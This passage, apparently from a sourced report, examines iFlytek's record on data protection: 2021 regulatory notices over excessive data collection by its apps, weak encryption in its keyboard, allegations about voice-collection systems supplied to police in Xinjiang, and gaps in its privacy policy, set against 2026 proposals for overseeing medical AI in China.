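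Other participants at the 2026 sessions were more specific. Qian (2026), in *Delegates Urge Stronger Oversight of AI in Healthcare at Two Sessions*, reports that Zhu Tongyu, a medical school vice-president and member of the political advisory body, called for minimum necessary use of data, tiered management, clear patient consent and an auditable record of each exchange. Zhu wanted hospitals to move from "not daring to share" to sharing by the rules. Cao Peng of the online retailer JD.com proposed a national platform for sharing health data to train medical AI, using techniques that let developers compute on records without seeing them. Zhu's measures would fill several gaps in Liu's proposal, and regulators could enforce them through Liu's entry test, because a clinic could refuse any product whose maker had not met them.

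Liu also wanted the state to include AI services in the basic public health package, which could open a large new market to companies that qualify. Strict requirements could protect patients but also favour large suppliers such as iFlytek, so it matters whether an independent body writes and applies them.

### iFlytek's own record

Chinese regulators criticised iFlytek's handling of personal data twice in the spring of 2021. In March the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology named its dubbing app, iFlytek Peiyin, among 136 apps whose makers had not fixed privacy violations in time. SCMP's *Data privacy* quotes a company spokesman as saying that iFlytek immediately reviewed the app and removed features that collected too much information.

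The second case involved a more important product, iFlytek's phone keyboard, which handles private messages and search terms. iFlytek was one of three companies that dominated the Chinese market for separately installed keyboards. On 1 May the Cyberspace Administration of China listed the keyboard among 33 apps that had broken the rules, most of them by collecting information unrelated to their service. It gave the operators ten working days to correct the problems, according to CGTN's *China says 33 apps gathered users' info irrelevant to services* (2021). iFlytek missed the deadline, and app stores removed the keyboard on 11 June. The company's shares fell 6 per cent that day, cutting its market value by 9.4 billion yuan, according to *Review on China's Recent Law Enforcement for Data Protection of Apps*, a bulletin from the law firm Garrigues.

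iFlytek acknowledged that the removal was due to violations of data collection rules. It said it had already made the corrections and was waiting for the regulators' approval, Deccan Herald (2021) reported. The keyboard was back in Android stores by 21 July with an offline mode that, according to its developers, does not allow the collection of user data (Liao (2021), in *Sogou, iFlytek Virtual Keyboards Return to App Stores*, covered the return).

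Garrigues counted 351 apps in the regulator's four announcements between 1 May and 11 June, and 74 per cent of them had collected unnecessary information. Baidu, Tencent and Sogou products were also listed. The notices are evidence that iFlytek followed a bad practice common in the industry and was slow to correct it, but not that it was unusually careless. They came before the Personal Information Protection Law took effect, so they are not findings under that law.

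In September 2023 Citizen Lab (2024), a research group at the University of Toronto, notified iFlytek that version 12.1.10 of its Android keyboard encrypted data so weakly that someone watching the network could recover what a user had typed. Unlike the 2021 cases, which concerned how much data the company collected, this one concerned how well it protected data sent to its servers. In a later study of keyboards from nine vendors, Citizen Lab advised people at particular risk to consider a keyboard that works entirely on the device. An entry standard like the one Liu proposed in 2026 could require outside testers to check for such flaws before a health product goes on sale.

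The most serious allegations against iFlytek concern its dealings with police. Human Rights Watch reported in October 2017 that the company had supplied voice-collection systems to police in Xinjiang and Anhui, and that the authorities were building a national database of voice samples, including samples from people not suspected of any crime. It said iFlytek had not answered its questions. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added iFlytek to its Entity List, linking the company to repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to organisations on the list. iFlytek said the listing would not greatly affect its operations, which did not address the accusation. The listing is a trade measure, not a court's finding on how the company handled data. The voice samples at issue are biometric data, which Chinese law now classes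 as sensitive.

The company also works in Xinjiang's schools. In another 2022 suggestion, Liu promoted an education programme to strengthen a shared Chinese national identity, and cited its regular use in 266 schools and kindergartens in Pishan county as a success. The summary in 中国科大报 does not describe what pupil data the programme collects.

iFlytek's public commitments on privacy are partly general. iFlytek's website calls visitors' privacy "very important" and asks them to accept all cookies. A privacy policy for one of its speech tools, *离线语音听写隐私政策*, is more concrete. Developers who build the tool into their own apps must comply with both 2021 data laws, tell users what personal information goes to iFlytek and why, and let them see, correct and delete it. They must also obtain a parent's consent for any user under 14. The tool's name describes it as offline dictation, yet the policy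 provides for sharing users' personal information with iFlytek. The company adds that it does not know or control how developers use the tool and accepts no responsibility for it. If a developer built a school app on the tool, iFlytek could receive children's data on the strength of consent that it had neither requested nor checked.
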